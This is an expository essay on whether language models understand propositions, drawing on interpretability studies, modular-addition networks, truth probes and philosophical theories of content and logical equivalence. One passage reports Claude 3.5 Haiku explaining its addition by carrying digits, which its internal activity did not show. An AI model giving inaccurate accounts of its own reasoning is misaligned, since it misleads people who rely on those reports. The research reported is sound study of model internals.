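*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

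A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so looking at individual neurons would not have settled this. Lindsey and colleagues instead trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and they often correspond to recognisable topics. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, dropped the weak influences, and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Together these activate features for saying "Austin".

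The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something other than a capital.

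Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which "California" features became active. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, there would have been no Texas step to replace. The result is good evidence that this step helped produce the original answer, though they also found a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

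Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Some agreement between the diagram and the interventions is automatic, because the procedure holds certain activations at values the researchers chose. The procedure does not guarantee the effect on the final answer, so they treat that effect as the most important evidence.

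### Intermediate conclusions that the model never writes

In July 2026 another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested many such intermediate steps. It introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens identifies a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that the lens would pick out concepts the model was ready to mention, not only the word it was about to write.

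When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

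Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, by about 17% in the median case, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If exchanging the animals had worked only because the pattern for "spider" contained part of the pattern for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth. In a calculation with two intermediate steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and finally 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

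A concept can appear in the lens even when the model is not using that pattern for the task. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. To continue the passage, the model must have used information about the language that it held in some other form.

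The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns across a wide band of layers. Accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't have to hold the steps internally once it has written them down. This would help explain why models depend more on their written reasoning when a question is hard for them.

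### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses several pathways in parallel. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a sum near 92. Another works out only the last digit. In this pathway, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

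When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Its internal activity in this conversation showed the same pathways as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but its method of adding came from whatever weight adjustments made its predictions more accurate.

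Claude's explanation describes a valid way to derive 95, but not the way Claude derived it. This is evidence against the claim that Claude understands how it adds, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it understands addition.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the end times of astronomical observations from a table and when it completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Stored answers to questions such as "36 + 59" would not explain these results.

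### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can describe a whole calculation only in much smaller networks. They often study modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach some limit n. On a clock face n is 12, so 5 + 9 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on such sums. The networks first memorised the training examples and only much later, and seemingly suddenly, learned to solve new ones. Their internal activity showed that a general method had been developing gradually, and that the networks later removed what they had memorised. In effect, each network was changing from LOOK-UP to EQUATION long before its answers showed it.

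The method treats numbers as angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/n, where the frequency f is how many times the numbers go round the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and the network can do this with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

A similar formula gives the sine. The result is a point at the angle for a + b, just as an hour hand that starts at 5 and moves forward nine hours points to 2.

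*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that some networks use this method, the Clock, while others with a slightly different design use another, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, whereas the Pizza only adds the positions of the two points, which is equivalent to taking their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is the same position as 2. The table shows three pairs whose sum is 2, with the numbers going round the circle once.

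| Pair | Where the Clock's point lies | Direction of the Pizza's midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | The full radius |
| 5 and 9 | 2 | 7 | Half the radius |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | None | Zero |

The directions of 1 and 7 are opposite, but the Pizza has to treat both as meaning 2. Its signal also gets weaker as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and there is no signal for 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre. Using several frequencies helps with this. If the numbers go round the circle twice, 4 and 10 both land where 8 was, so their midpoint is at the full distance from the centre.

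*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This challenges their use, over the previous two years, as a standard example of systems that compute the same function by different algorithms. Under the theorem, a number within a limited range can be identified from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4 is 11. In one network that added modulo 59, a group of neurons responded to roughly every fourth number. It took several groups with different spacings to identify the sum.

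For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the trained networks from the original study and plotted the activations for one frequency from each. Both plots were filled discs, as the Pizza method predicts, whereas a Clock would give a ring. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a Pizza from a Clock. The researchers proved that under certain conditions a Clock cannot arise at this stage, and they report that trained networks almost always meet those conditions. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

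*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still treats the account of Nanda and colleagues as established, so the question may not be closed. The paper studies modular multiplication, for which earlier researchers had found only a tangle of frequencies. Arranging the numbers by their exponents removed the tangle. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network was multiplying numbers by adding their exponents, but this was hard to see with a mathematical tool designed for adding the numbers themselves.

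These disputes make it harder to say whether two systems reason in the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks differ in some details of their neurons. Whether they use different algorithms depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

### The same content in different words

If a model grasps what a sentence means, its activations might be similar for other sentences with the same meaning. Good evidence supports this for translations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, although only ten were among the most influential in all three. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question used.

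Translating a sentence usually preserves its logical structure, but restating it in a logically equivalent form may change that structure. A model could represent "If the bakery is open, the lamp is on" similarly in English and French and still treat the equivalent sentence "If the lamp is off, the bakery is closed" as a separate claim.

Chalmers describes how researchers altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This suggests that the model had stored a link from the tower to the city rather than a fact it could use in both directions. However, the editing method may have caused this failure by changing one link and leaving unchanged others that normally go with it.

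Truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, have a similar problem with negation. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that such probes fail to generalise to negated statements. This may be because a probe trained on affirmative statements learns to detect whether the words usually occur together. "Paris" and "France" occur together in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France", so a probe that relied on this association would do well on affirmative statements but badly on negated ones.

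*Probing the Geometry of Truth* questions the conclusion and hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. It trains four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tests them on negations of those statements, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the hypothesis is correct, the earlier failure may be a weakness of particular models rather than of truth probes in general.

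Even a perfect truth probe would classify both "Paris is in France" and "2 + 2 = 4" as true, although their content differs, so it would not show that a model represents equivalent sentences alike. For a better test, researchers could look for a pattern specific to the rule about the lamp, alter that pattern while the model processes one version of the rule, and check whether the change also affects the model's answers about the other version.

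### From concepts to propositions

Researchers would first have to find a pattern that represents a whole proposition, but most of their tools find only concepts. "Bakery", "open", "lamp" and "on" might all be active when a model processes "If the bakery is open, the lamp is on", and just as active for "If the lamp is on, the bakery is open", which is a different claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the Jacobian lens has the same limitation, since a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts fit together.

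Chalmers calls for "propositional interpretability", which would explain a system through its attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is a war. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that it aims to win, that it is 80% confident a certain queen move would win, and that it therefore intends to make that move. He also proposes "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. This would show whether a system had reached a conclusion from its premises or in some other way.

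Each existing method provides only part of this. Probes can find propositions, as in Othello, but researchers must choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Tools that discover features without this guidance mostly find concepts. No tool could have a separate feature for every proposition, because there are too many. Chalmers sees some promise in work by Feng and colleagues, whose probes find the names and countries mentioned in a text, then detect which name the model has linked to which country. The probes recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only those of a fixed form. None of these methods yet distinguishes well between beliefs, goals and probabilities.

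A more basic obstacle is that philosophers have no complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one proposition rather than another. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition. Theories based on use handle abstract ideas better, but often leave several interpretations open. Many philosophers also think that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, so internal activity alone would not determine what it represents. A complete log of a system's beliefs would also be endless, because anyone who believes that the bakery is open arguably also believes that the bakery is open or it is snowing, and any other sentence could replace "it is snowing". Chalmers would therefore record only the judgements that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

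The strongest objection to logging an AI system's attitudes is that AI systems have none, because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that one can define attitudes broadly enough to avoid the dispute. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, whether or not it has beliefs. Researchers who disagree about AI minds can therefore still log attitudes in this broad sense. But such a log would not show that a system understands propositions in any way that a thermostat does not.

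### Correct information behind a wrong answer

Internal evidence can also suggest that a model has got something right even though its answer is wrong. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave language models logic questions whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown", and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the three answers instead of letting it write freely. On 1,000 questions with unfamiliar wording, Qwen3.5-9B gave the highest probability to "unknown" 999 times. Since each answer was correct equally often, it scored 33.3%, no better than chance. A probe on the model's activations just before it answered identified the correct answer 83.0% of the time.

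To find out whether the model's own scores also contained this information, Yan and colleagues added a fixed number to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false" on every question. They chose the two numbers so that the three answers would come up about equally often on a separate set of questions, without looking at the correct answers. This is how the correction worked on one question whose answer was "true":

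| | "True" | "Unknown" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Added number | 3.25 | 0 | 1.55 |
| New score | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

The model's answer is the one with the highest score, so it changed from "unknown" to "true". The same two numbers apply to every question, so they contain no information about any particular one. Accuracy rose to 60.2%, with 371 answers becoming right and 102 becoming wrong. It would have stayed near a third if the original scores had been unrelated to the correct answers. On ProofWriter, a set of logic questions in ordinary language, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 67.8%. As few as 25 questions were enough to choose the two numbers.

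Yan and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures of reasoning hide "intact internal logic", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The scores evidently contain information about the correct answers, but the model may have got that information from a shortcut. The improvement persisted on questions that a program could not answer by looking at which words occurred, but this rules out only one kind of shortcut. About 40% of the corrected answers on the first set were still wrong.

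### What each account can learn from the inside

On a model-based account, internal evidence bears directly on understanding. The small networks provide some of the best evidence because they represent numbers as points evenly spaced on a circle, which have the same structure as addition modulo n. Claude's method for 36 + 59 is harder to judge because it captures the size and the last digit of the sum, but the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying. A supporter of this account would have to say whether understanding addition requires an internal counterpart of carrying, or only some structure that reliably gives the right sums.

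On an ability-based account, a system's internal workings are not part of its understanding, but they can show how far its abilities extend. Someone who knows how Claude adds can predict that if its estimate is too far off, its answer will probably have the right last digit but be wrong by ten. Whether Qwen3.5-9B could answer the logic questions depends on whether two added numbers count as part of the system. The model almost always chose "unknown" on its own but did much better with those numbers added.

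Whether a model uses the same representation for many purposes matters to both accounts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this by replacing the model's representation of France with that of China as it processed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the correct answer for China each time. Across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the right new answer in 76 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only faintly visible in the lens. The model may not have used a single representation in those cases, or the lens may have failed to find it.

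## When logically equivalent sentences have the same content

When a system accepts one sentence and rejects a logically equivalent one, it may have misread one of them, or it may have understood both and failed to recognize that they are equivalent. The first explanation fits best if the two sentences have the same content, and the second if their contents differ. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether logically equivalent sentences have the same content.

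"It is raining" and "It is raining, and it is snowing or not snowing" are logically equivalent, because the clause about snow is true whatever the weather. But only the second requires the concept of snow. A child who has never heard of snow can understand the first sentence, believe it and fetch an umbrella, but will not understand the second.

### Logical and necessary equivalence

The rain sentences are equivalent because of their form, so they would stay equivalent if any other statements replaced "it is raining" and "it is snowing". But logic does not guarantee that "There is water in the glass" and "There is H₂O in the glass" agree, and chemists had to discover that they do. Most philosophers now think that water could not have been any other substance. If so, the two sentences are true in the same possible worlds (complete ways things could have been), which makes them necessarily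 equivalent. Logically equivalent sentences are also necessarily equivalent, but the water sentences show that necessarily equivalent sentences need not be logically equivalent.

Max Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in 1975 for contexts that distinguish logically equivalent sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), philosophers now also use it for distinctions between necessarily equivalent ones. Testers have good reason to keep logical and necessary equivalence apart. A system may treat the water sentences differently only because it lacks some chemistry, but missing facts about the weather would not explain why it treats the rain sentences differently.

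### Propositions as sets of possible worlds

On the possible-worlds view, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The two rain sentences are true in the same worlds, so they express the same proposition. "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's last theorem also express the same proposition, if mathematical truths hold in every world.

Robert Stalnaker, the best-known defender of this view, starts from what beliefs do rather than from sentences. A belief helps guide action by ruling out some possibilities and leaving others open. Someone who believes the longer rain sentence has ruled out the same possibilities as someone who believes the shorter one, and has the same reason to take an umbrella. The view also makes it easy to attribute beliefs to animals, since a dog can expect its owner home without a sentence in mind.

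The main difficulty is the problem of logical omniscience. In Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 logic of knowledge, a person knows A if A is true in every world compatible with what she knows. If she knows A, and A entails B, then B is also true in all those worlds, so she knows B too. She also knows every logical truth, however long, because logical truths hold in all worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, anyone who knows the axioms already knows it, yet mathematicians are still looking for a proof.

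Stalnaker replied that such ignorance concerns language. On his view, a person who seems to doubt a necessary truth already accepts the proposition, since "2 + 2 = 4" expresses the same one, but she has not realised that this particular sentence expresses it too. The reply is plausible for a sentence with six negations, which are easy to lose track of, but much less plausible for Goldbach's conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a mathematician who doubts the conjecture knows what "even", "prime" and "sum" mean and how the sentence combines them, so her doubt is about whether it is true.

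Hartry Field raised a further problem. Which proposition a sentence expresses follows from the meanings of its words and the rules for combining them. If the mathematician knows those meanings and rules, then by the omniscience principle she also knows which proposition the sentence expresses, so she doesn't have the ignorance Stalnaker relied on.

David Lewis suggested that a mind can hold its beliefs in separate fragments. Someone may believe A in one frame of mind and "if A then B" in another, and never combine them. This describes some human lapses well, but a student can hold all the premises of an exercise in a single frame of mind and still not see that the conclusion follows.

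### Frege's test

Gottlob Frege distinguished propositions more finely. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can accept that the morning star shines by reflected sunlight and doubt that the evening star does. Frege concluded that the two names differ in sense (roughly, how each presents the planet) and that the sentences therefore express different propositions, which he called "thoughts".

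*Frege's Epistemic Criterion of Thought Individuation* (Hawkins, 2022) examines Frege's 1906 test, under which two sentences express the same thought if anyone who grasps both and accepts either must "straightaway" accept the other. "The Greeks defeated the Persians" and its passive form pass this test, but the two sentences about Venus fail it.

Anyone who grasps both rain sentences and accepts the first must at once accept the second, because anyone who grasps the clause about snow must immediately accept it. On a simple reading of Frege's test, the two sentences therefore express the same thought. Frege avoided this result by excluding sentences that contain such a clause, so his test doesn't settle whether the two have the same content. The child from the tropics isn't evidence that their content differs, since the test applies only to people who grasp both sentences. Michael Beaney has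 objected that this restriction makes the test circular, because one must already know what content a sentence has before one can say who grasps it. Anyone who wanted to use the test on an AI system would have a similar problem, since they would first need to know whether the system grasps the sentences, which is what they hoped to find out.

In the same year, in a letter to Edmund Husserl, Frege proposed a different test. Roughly, two sentences express the same thought if assuming that one is true and the other false leads to a contradiction by the laws of logic alone. This comes close to saying that logically equivalent sentences have the same content. Jean van Heijenoort objected that, under Frege's own logic, the test gives "2² = 4" and "2 + 2 = 4" the same sense, which Frege denied elsewhere. Hawkins agrees and adds that the test separates "This dog howled" from "This cur howled", which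 Frege regarded as the same thought in different tones. Sander (2016) nevertheless argues in *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit* that the logical test was Frege's official one, and that Frege's remarks about what people would accept only illustrate it by imagining completely rational thinkers.

Frege's remarks on particular cases do not settle whether logically equivalent sentences express the same thought. He wrote in about 1897 that contraposition, the step from "if P then Q" to "if not Q then not P", does not change a sentence's sense. By that standard, "If the bakery is open, the lamp is on" and "If the lamp is off, the bakery is closed" express the same thought. *Frege on Compound Thoughts* points out that his later essay on negation suggests that equivalent sentences with different structures express different thoughts, while another of his essays treats them as expressing the same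 thought.

### Structure and subject matter

Rudolf Carnap, whose work on meaning helped lead to possible-worlds semantics, found that logical equivalence was too coarse a standard for reports of belief. In 1947 he proposed a stricter relation called intensional isomorphism. Roughly, according to a summary in the online reference nLab, two sentences have this relation if and only if they match part by part, with each part logically equivalent to its counterpart. "Brother" and "male sibling" apply to the same people, but the first is a single element and the second has two. This explains how "A brother is a male sibling" can be informative when "A brother is a brother" is not.

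*Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (Church, 1954) discusses the criterion that follows from Carnap's analysis, on which two sentences express the same belief if and only if they are intensionally isomorphic. The rain sentences clearly do not meet this criterion, since nothing in the first corresponds to the clause about snow. But the criterion may still be too loose in one respect. If two single words are equivalent only because of a difficult theorem, sentences that differ only in those words will meet it, although someone who does not know the theorem could believe one and doubt the other. Church's alternative required the corresponding parts to be synonyms.

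Other philosophers keep the possible worlds but add to them. In one approach, a proposition pairs the set of worlds where a sentence is true with the sentence's topic. Words such as "and", "or" and "not" add no topic of their own. The two rain sentences are true in the same worlds but differ in topic, because only the second is about snow. The two lamp sentences share both worlds and topic, so they have the same content.

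Truthmaker semantics, which Kit Fine has done most to develop, gives the same results by specifying what would make each sentence true. Let r⁺ be the state of its raining, s⁺ the state of its snowing and s⁻ the state of its not snowing.

- r⁺ alone makes "It is raining" true.
- Either r⁺ with s⁺, or r⁺ with s⁻, makes "It is raining, and it is snowing or not snowing" true.

The lists differ, so the contents differ. The lamp sentences have identical lists on logicians' usual reading of "if". The bakery's being closed makes both sentences true, and so does the lamp's being on.

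| View | The two lamp sentences | The two rain sentences | "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's last theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible worlds | Same | Same | Same |
| Frege's 1906 test of acceptance | Same, if contraposition is immediate | No verdict | Different |
| Carnap's isomorphism | Different | Different | Different |
| Worlds plus topic | Same | Different | Different |

### What fine distinctions cost

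Philosophers who hold that some logically equivalent sentences differ in content need a principled way to decide which ones do. If every difference in wording counted, each sentence would have its own proposition, and there would be little point in talking about propositions, which are supposed to be what different sentences can share. "It is windy and rainy" surely has the same content as "It is rainy and windy", though Carnap's criterion, taken strictly, separates them. A tired or confused person might also believe "A and B" without concluding A, so a theory that tracked everything people can believe separately would have to distinguish almost all sentences.

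There may also be no single right degree of fineness for distinguishing the contents of sentences. Lois Lane knows that Clark Kent is in New York but not that Superman is, so "knows" distinguishes two sentences about the same man. "Because" does not, since whatever explains Clark Kent's being in New York also explains Superman's being there. However, "because" distinguishes some sentences that "knows" does not. Lois knows that Clark loves a certain museum exactly when she knows that the sentence "Clark loves the museum" is true. But the sentence is true because he loves the museum, while he does not love the museum because he loves it. If this is right, testing whether a system knows that something is true may require a different list of equivalent sentences from testing whether it grasps why.

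Timothy Williamson thinks these distinctions are mostly illusions. In *Hyperintensionality* (Fine, 2026), the transcript of his debate with Fine, he defends possible-worlds propositions as simple, well understood and known to be consistent. Very fine-grained views face a contradiction called the Russell–Myhill paradox. Suppose that for every collection of propositions there is a different proposition stating that all its members are true. Then there are at least as many propositions as collections of propositions. But Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members. For example, three propositions form eight collections, including the empty one. Defenders of fine-grained views can avoid the contradiction only by adding restrictions that complicate the theory.

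Williamson also distrusts the intuitions behind these views. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, and "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false. Yet "furze" and "gorse" are words for the same plant, and he says they have the same meaning. He suggests that people judge a "because" sentence by whether it would helpfully answer "why?", and then mistake unhelpfulness for falsehood.

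Fine responds that not every example depends on wording. Suppose a parent tells Johnny that he may have ice cream. Johnny reasons that having ice cream is logically equivalent to either having ice cream or having both ice cream and chocolate. He also assumes that permission to do either of two things is permission to do each, so he takes the chocolate as well. According to Fine, the two descriptions have different contents, so Johnny was not entitled to replace one with the other. Fine admits that there are arguments on the other side. For instance, one could accept the replacement but deny that permission to do either of two things is always permission to do each. Williamson objects to the theory behind Fine's explanation because it is hard to say what makes "There are no dragons" true except that there are no dragons.

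### Understanding as mastery of inferences

Inferentialists explain a sentence's content by what follows from it and what it follows from. Robert Brandom compares a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever something red appears. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, but it cannot infer that the thing is coloured or that it is not green. Brandom holds that grasping the concept of red means, at least in part, being able to make such inferences.

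The approach is most precise for logical words. Besson describes the view that two rules, modus ponens and conditional proof, fix the meaning of "if". Conditional proof allows a person to assert "if P then Q" once she has derived Q from the assumption P. The proof about Ann and the bakery used this rule to end its assumptions. On this view, understanding "if" means being competent with both rules.

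On this view, someone can understand "if" and "not" without recognising contraposition at once, because deriving it from the basic rules takes a short argument. Given "if P then Q", assume not Q and then assume P. Modus ponens gives Q, which contradicts not Q, so P is false. Conditional proof then gives "if not Q then not P". Someone could be competent with each rule and still not have put the steps together.

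In 2007 Williamson argued that no such rule is a condition of understanding. He imagines Peter, a native speaker of English who denies that every vixen is a female fox. Peter thinks that a sentence beginning "every vixen" is true only if there is at least one vixen, and he believes a conspiracy theory that foxes do not exist. But he learned the words in the usual way and uses them in conversation like everyone else. People who argue with him think he is wrong about foxes and logic, not about what the words mean.

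The logician Vann McGee rejected modus ponens as a general rule. In his example, polls before the 1980 American presidential election put the Republican Ronald Reagan first, the Democrat Jimmy Carter second, and another Republican, John Anderson, far behind. It seemed true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. It also seemed true that a Republican would win. But few people would have concluded that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. McGee may have been wrong to blame modus ponens, but he clearly understood the word "if".

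An inferentialist can reply that Peter and McGee still have the ordinary inclination to infer, but their theories override it. Or she can require only that a person get most inferences right, without requiring any particular one. The second reply seems more useful for testing. Williamson's cases show that a competent speaker can reject any given inference, but they don't show that someone could reject nearly all the inferences involving a word and still understand it. Peter's one unusual answer is compatible with understanding because so many of his other answers are normal and he can explain why this one is not. A tester should therefore look at the pattern of a system's answers and be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single one.

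### What a failed equivalence test would show

Suppose a system accepts "If the bakery is open, the lamp is on" and rejects "If the lamp is off, the bakery is closed". On the possible-worlds view, it has accepted and rejected the same proposition. It must have either mishandled the sentences, perhaps by losing track of the negations in the second, or failed to connect two parts of what it believes. On Carnap's view, the sentences express different propositions, and the system may understand both fully but have made a logical error in moving between them.

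A further question can help separate these diagnoses. The bakery can be open or closed and the lamp on or off, and the tester asks of each of the four combinations whether it would make the second sentence false. If the system picks only the open bakery with the lamp off, it evidently knows what the sentence rules out. That makes Stalnaker's explanation less plausible and a mistake in reasoning more likely. If the system picks the wrong case, it has probably misread the sentence.

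The choice of view matters even more with the rain sentences. Failure on the longer one might show only that the system has trouble with snow. On a view that includes topics in a sentence's content, this would be no evidence against the system's grasp of "It is raining". The lamp sentences are therefore the better test, since they contain the same concepts and have the same content on several otherwise different views.

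People also treat equivalent descriptions differently. They are more likely to expect a job application to succeed when told it has a 40% chance of success than when told it has a 60% chance of failure. Such a difference doesn't by itself prove a lack of understanding, because by that standard hardly anyone would understand percentages.

### Demanding success on every equivalent form

*Bhatt Conjectures* (Bhatt, 2025) makes logical equivalence part of its proposed definition of reasoning. Under that definition, a system reasons about a class of problems if and only if it produces a correct solution from any logically equivalent representation of the premises and keeps a high success rate on problems whose surface form is unlike anything in its training. One suggested test restates the rules of Sudoku in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not".

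The word "any" is too strong. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is logically true. It follows that no program can determine, for every pair of sentences, whether they are equivalent, because a sentence is logically true exactly when it is equivalent to "It is raining or not raining". If the class of problems is all questions about whether one first-order sentence follows from others, a program that met Bhatt's first condition would answer every one correctly, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

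This argument doesn't apply to a narrower class of problems. If the only logical words in two sentences are "and", "or", "if" and "not", a program can check whether the sentences are equivalent by trying every combination of true and false for their parts. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n parts, which is 4 for the lamp sentences, about a million for 20 parts and about 10³⁰ for 100. Other methods are often much faster, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Even for these problems, no physical system could recognize every equivalent form, because anyone can lengthen a sentence by repeatedly adding "and it is snowing or not snowing" until it no longer fits in the system's memory.

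Bhatt's definition of understanding is even more demanding. A system understands a domain only if, for every proposition about the domain, it can recover the truth value from any representation that preserves that value. By this definition, nobody who is unsure about Goldbach's conjecture understands arithmetic. The definition therefore makes logical omniscience, which was a problem for the possible-worlds view, a requirement for understanding.

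Bhatt acknowledges that testing all equivalent representations is an unsolved problem. In his conclusion, he describes his criteria as necessary but not sufficient, although his definitions use "if and only if". The objection applies to either version, because a condition that no person can meet is not necessary for something that people do. There is still better evidence that a system understands a proposition if it handles more kinds of rewording, and how much better depends on which rewordings the tester chose.

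### Who decides which equivalences are obvious

A more reasonable requirement is that a system recognise obvious equivalences. To repair Frege's test, Hawkins similarly proposes that two sentences express the same thought if and only if it is trivial that one is true exactly when the other is. Anyone who grasps "A and B" can see without working anything out that "B and A" is true in the same cases, whereas showing that "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's last theorem required proving the theorem.

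The view that trivially equivalent sentences have the same content has a problem with long chains. A logician can often turn one sentence into a very different one through fifty small rewritings, each of them trivial. If each step preserves content, the first and last sentences have the same content, even though their equivalence may be far from trivial. A tester can ignore this puzzle, since she only has to decide which equivalences to expect a system to recognise and need not claim that the sentences have the same content.

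The test designer still has to decide which equivalences are obvious. She could ask competent speakers, but a logician and a new student will give different answers, and the job-application example shows that people can miss even a very simple equivalence. She could instead count the steps in the shortest proof, but that number depends on the rules of the proof system. Contraposition takes several steps from modus ponens and conditional proof, but only one in a system that includes it as a rule. It would be sensible to choose equivalences that have short proofs and that nearly all the people in a trial accept, and to fix the list before testing any system. The test can also include harder equivalences to measure reasoning skill, but failing those would not suggest that a system had misunderstood the sentences.

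Williamson's point applies to this list too. Many people find it obvious that "It is not the case that the bakery is not open" is equivalent to "The bakery is open". But some logicians reject the general rule for inferring A from "not not A", and they understand "not" at least as well as anyone else. They reject the rule in every argument of the relevant kind and give reasons. If a system uses the rule freely in arguments about bakeries but rejects it in arguments about buses, its behavior needs another explanation.

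## Asking the same question in logically equivalent forms

In an equivalence test, a tester asks a system the same question in several logically equivalent forms and checks whether the answers agree. The tester doesn't need to see the system's internal activity or grade its reasoning. In 2026, some models tested this way answered almost every plain question correctly but often changed their answers when testers contraposed a premise or added two negations. Some of these disagreements come from flaws in the tests, because supposedly equivalent questions can mean different things.

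### From one question to seven

The table takes one question through the usual changes. Dots stand for wording that stays as it was in the base question.

| Form | Premises and question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Whenever the baker opens the shop, she lights the lamp. She opened the shop today. Did she light the lamp? | Yes |
| Contraposition | Whenever the baker does not light the lamp, she does not open the shop. … | Yes |
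| Quantifier rewriting | There is no day on which the baker opens the shop and does not light the lamp. … | Yes |
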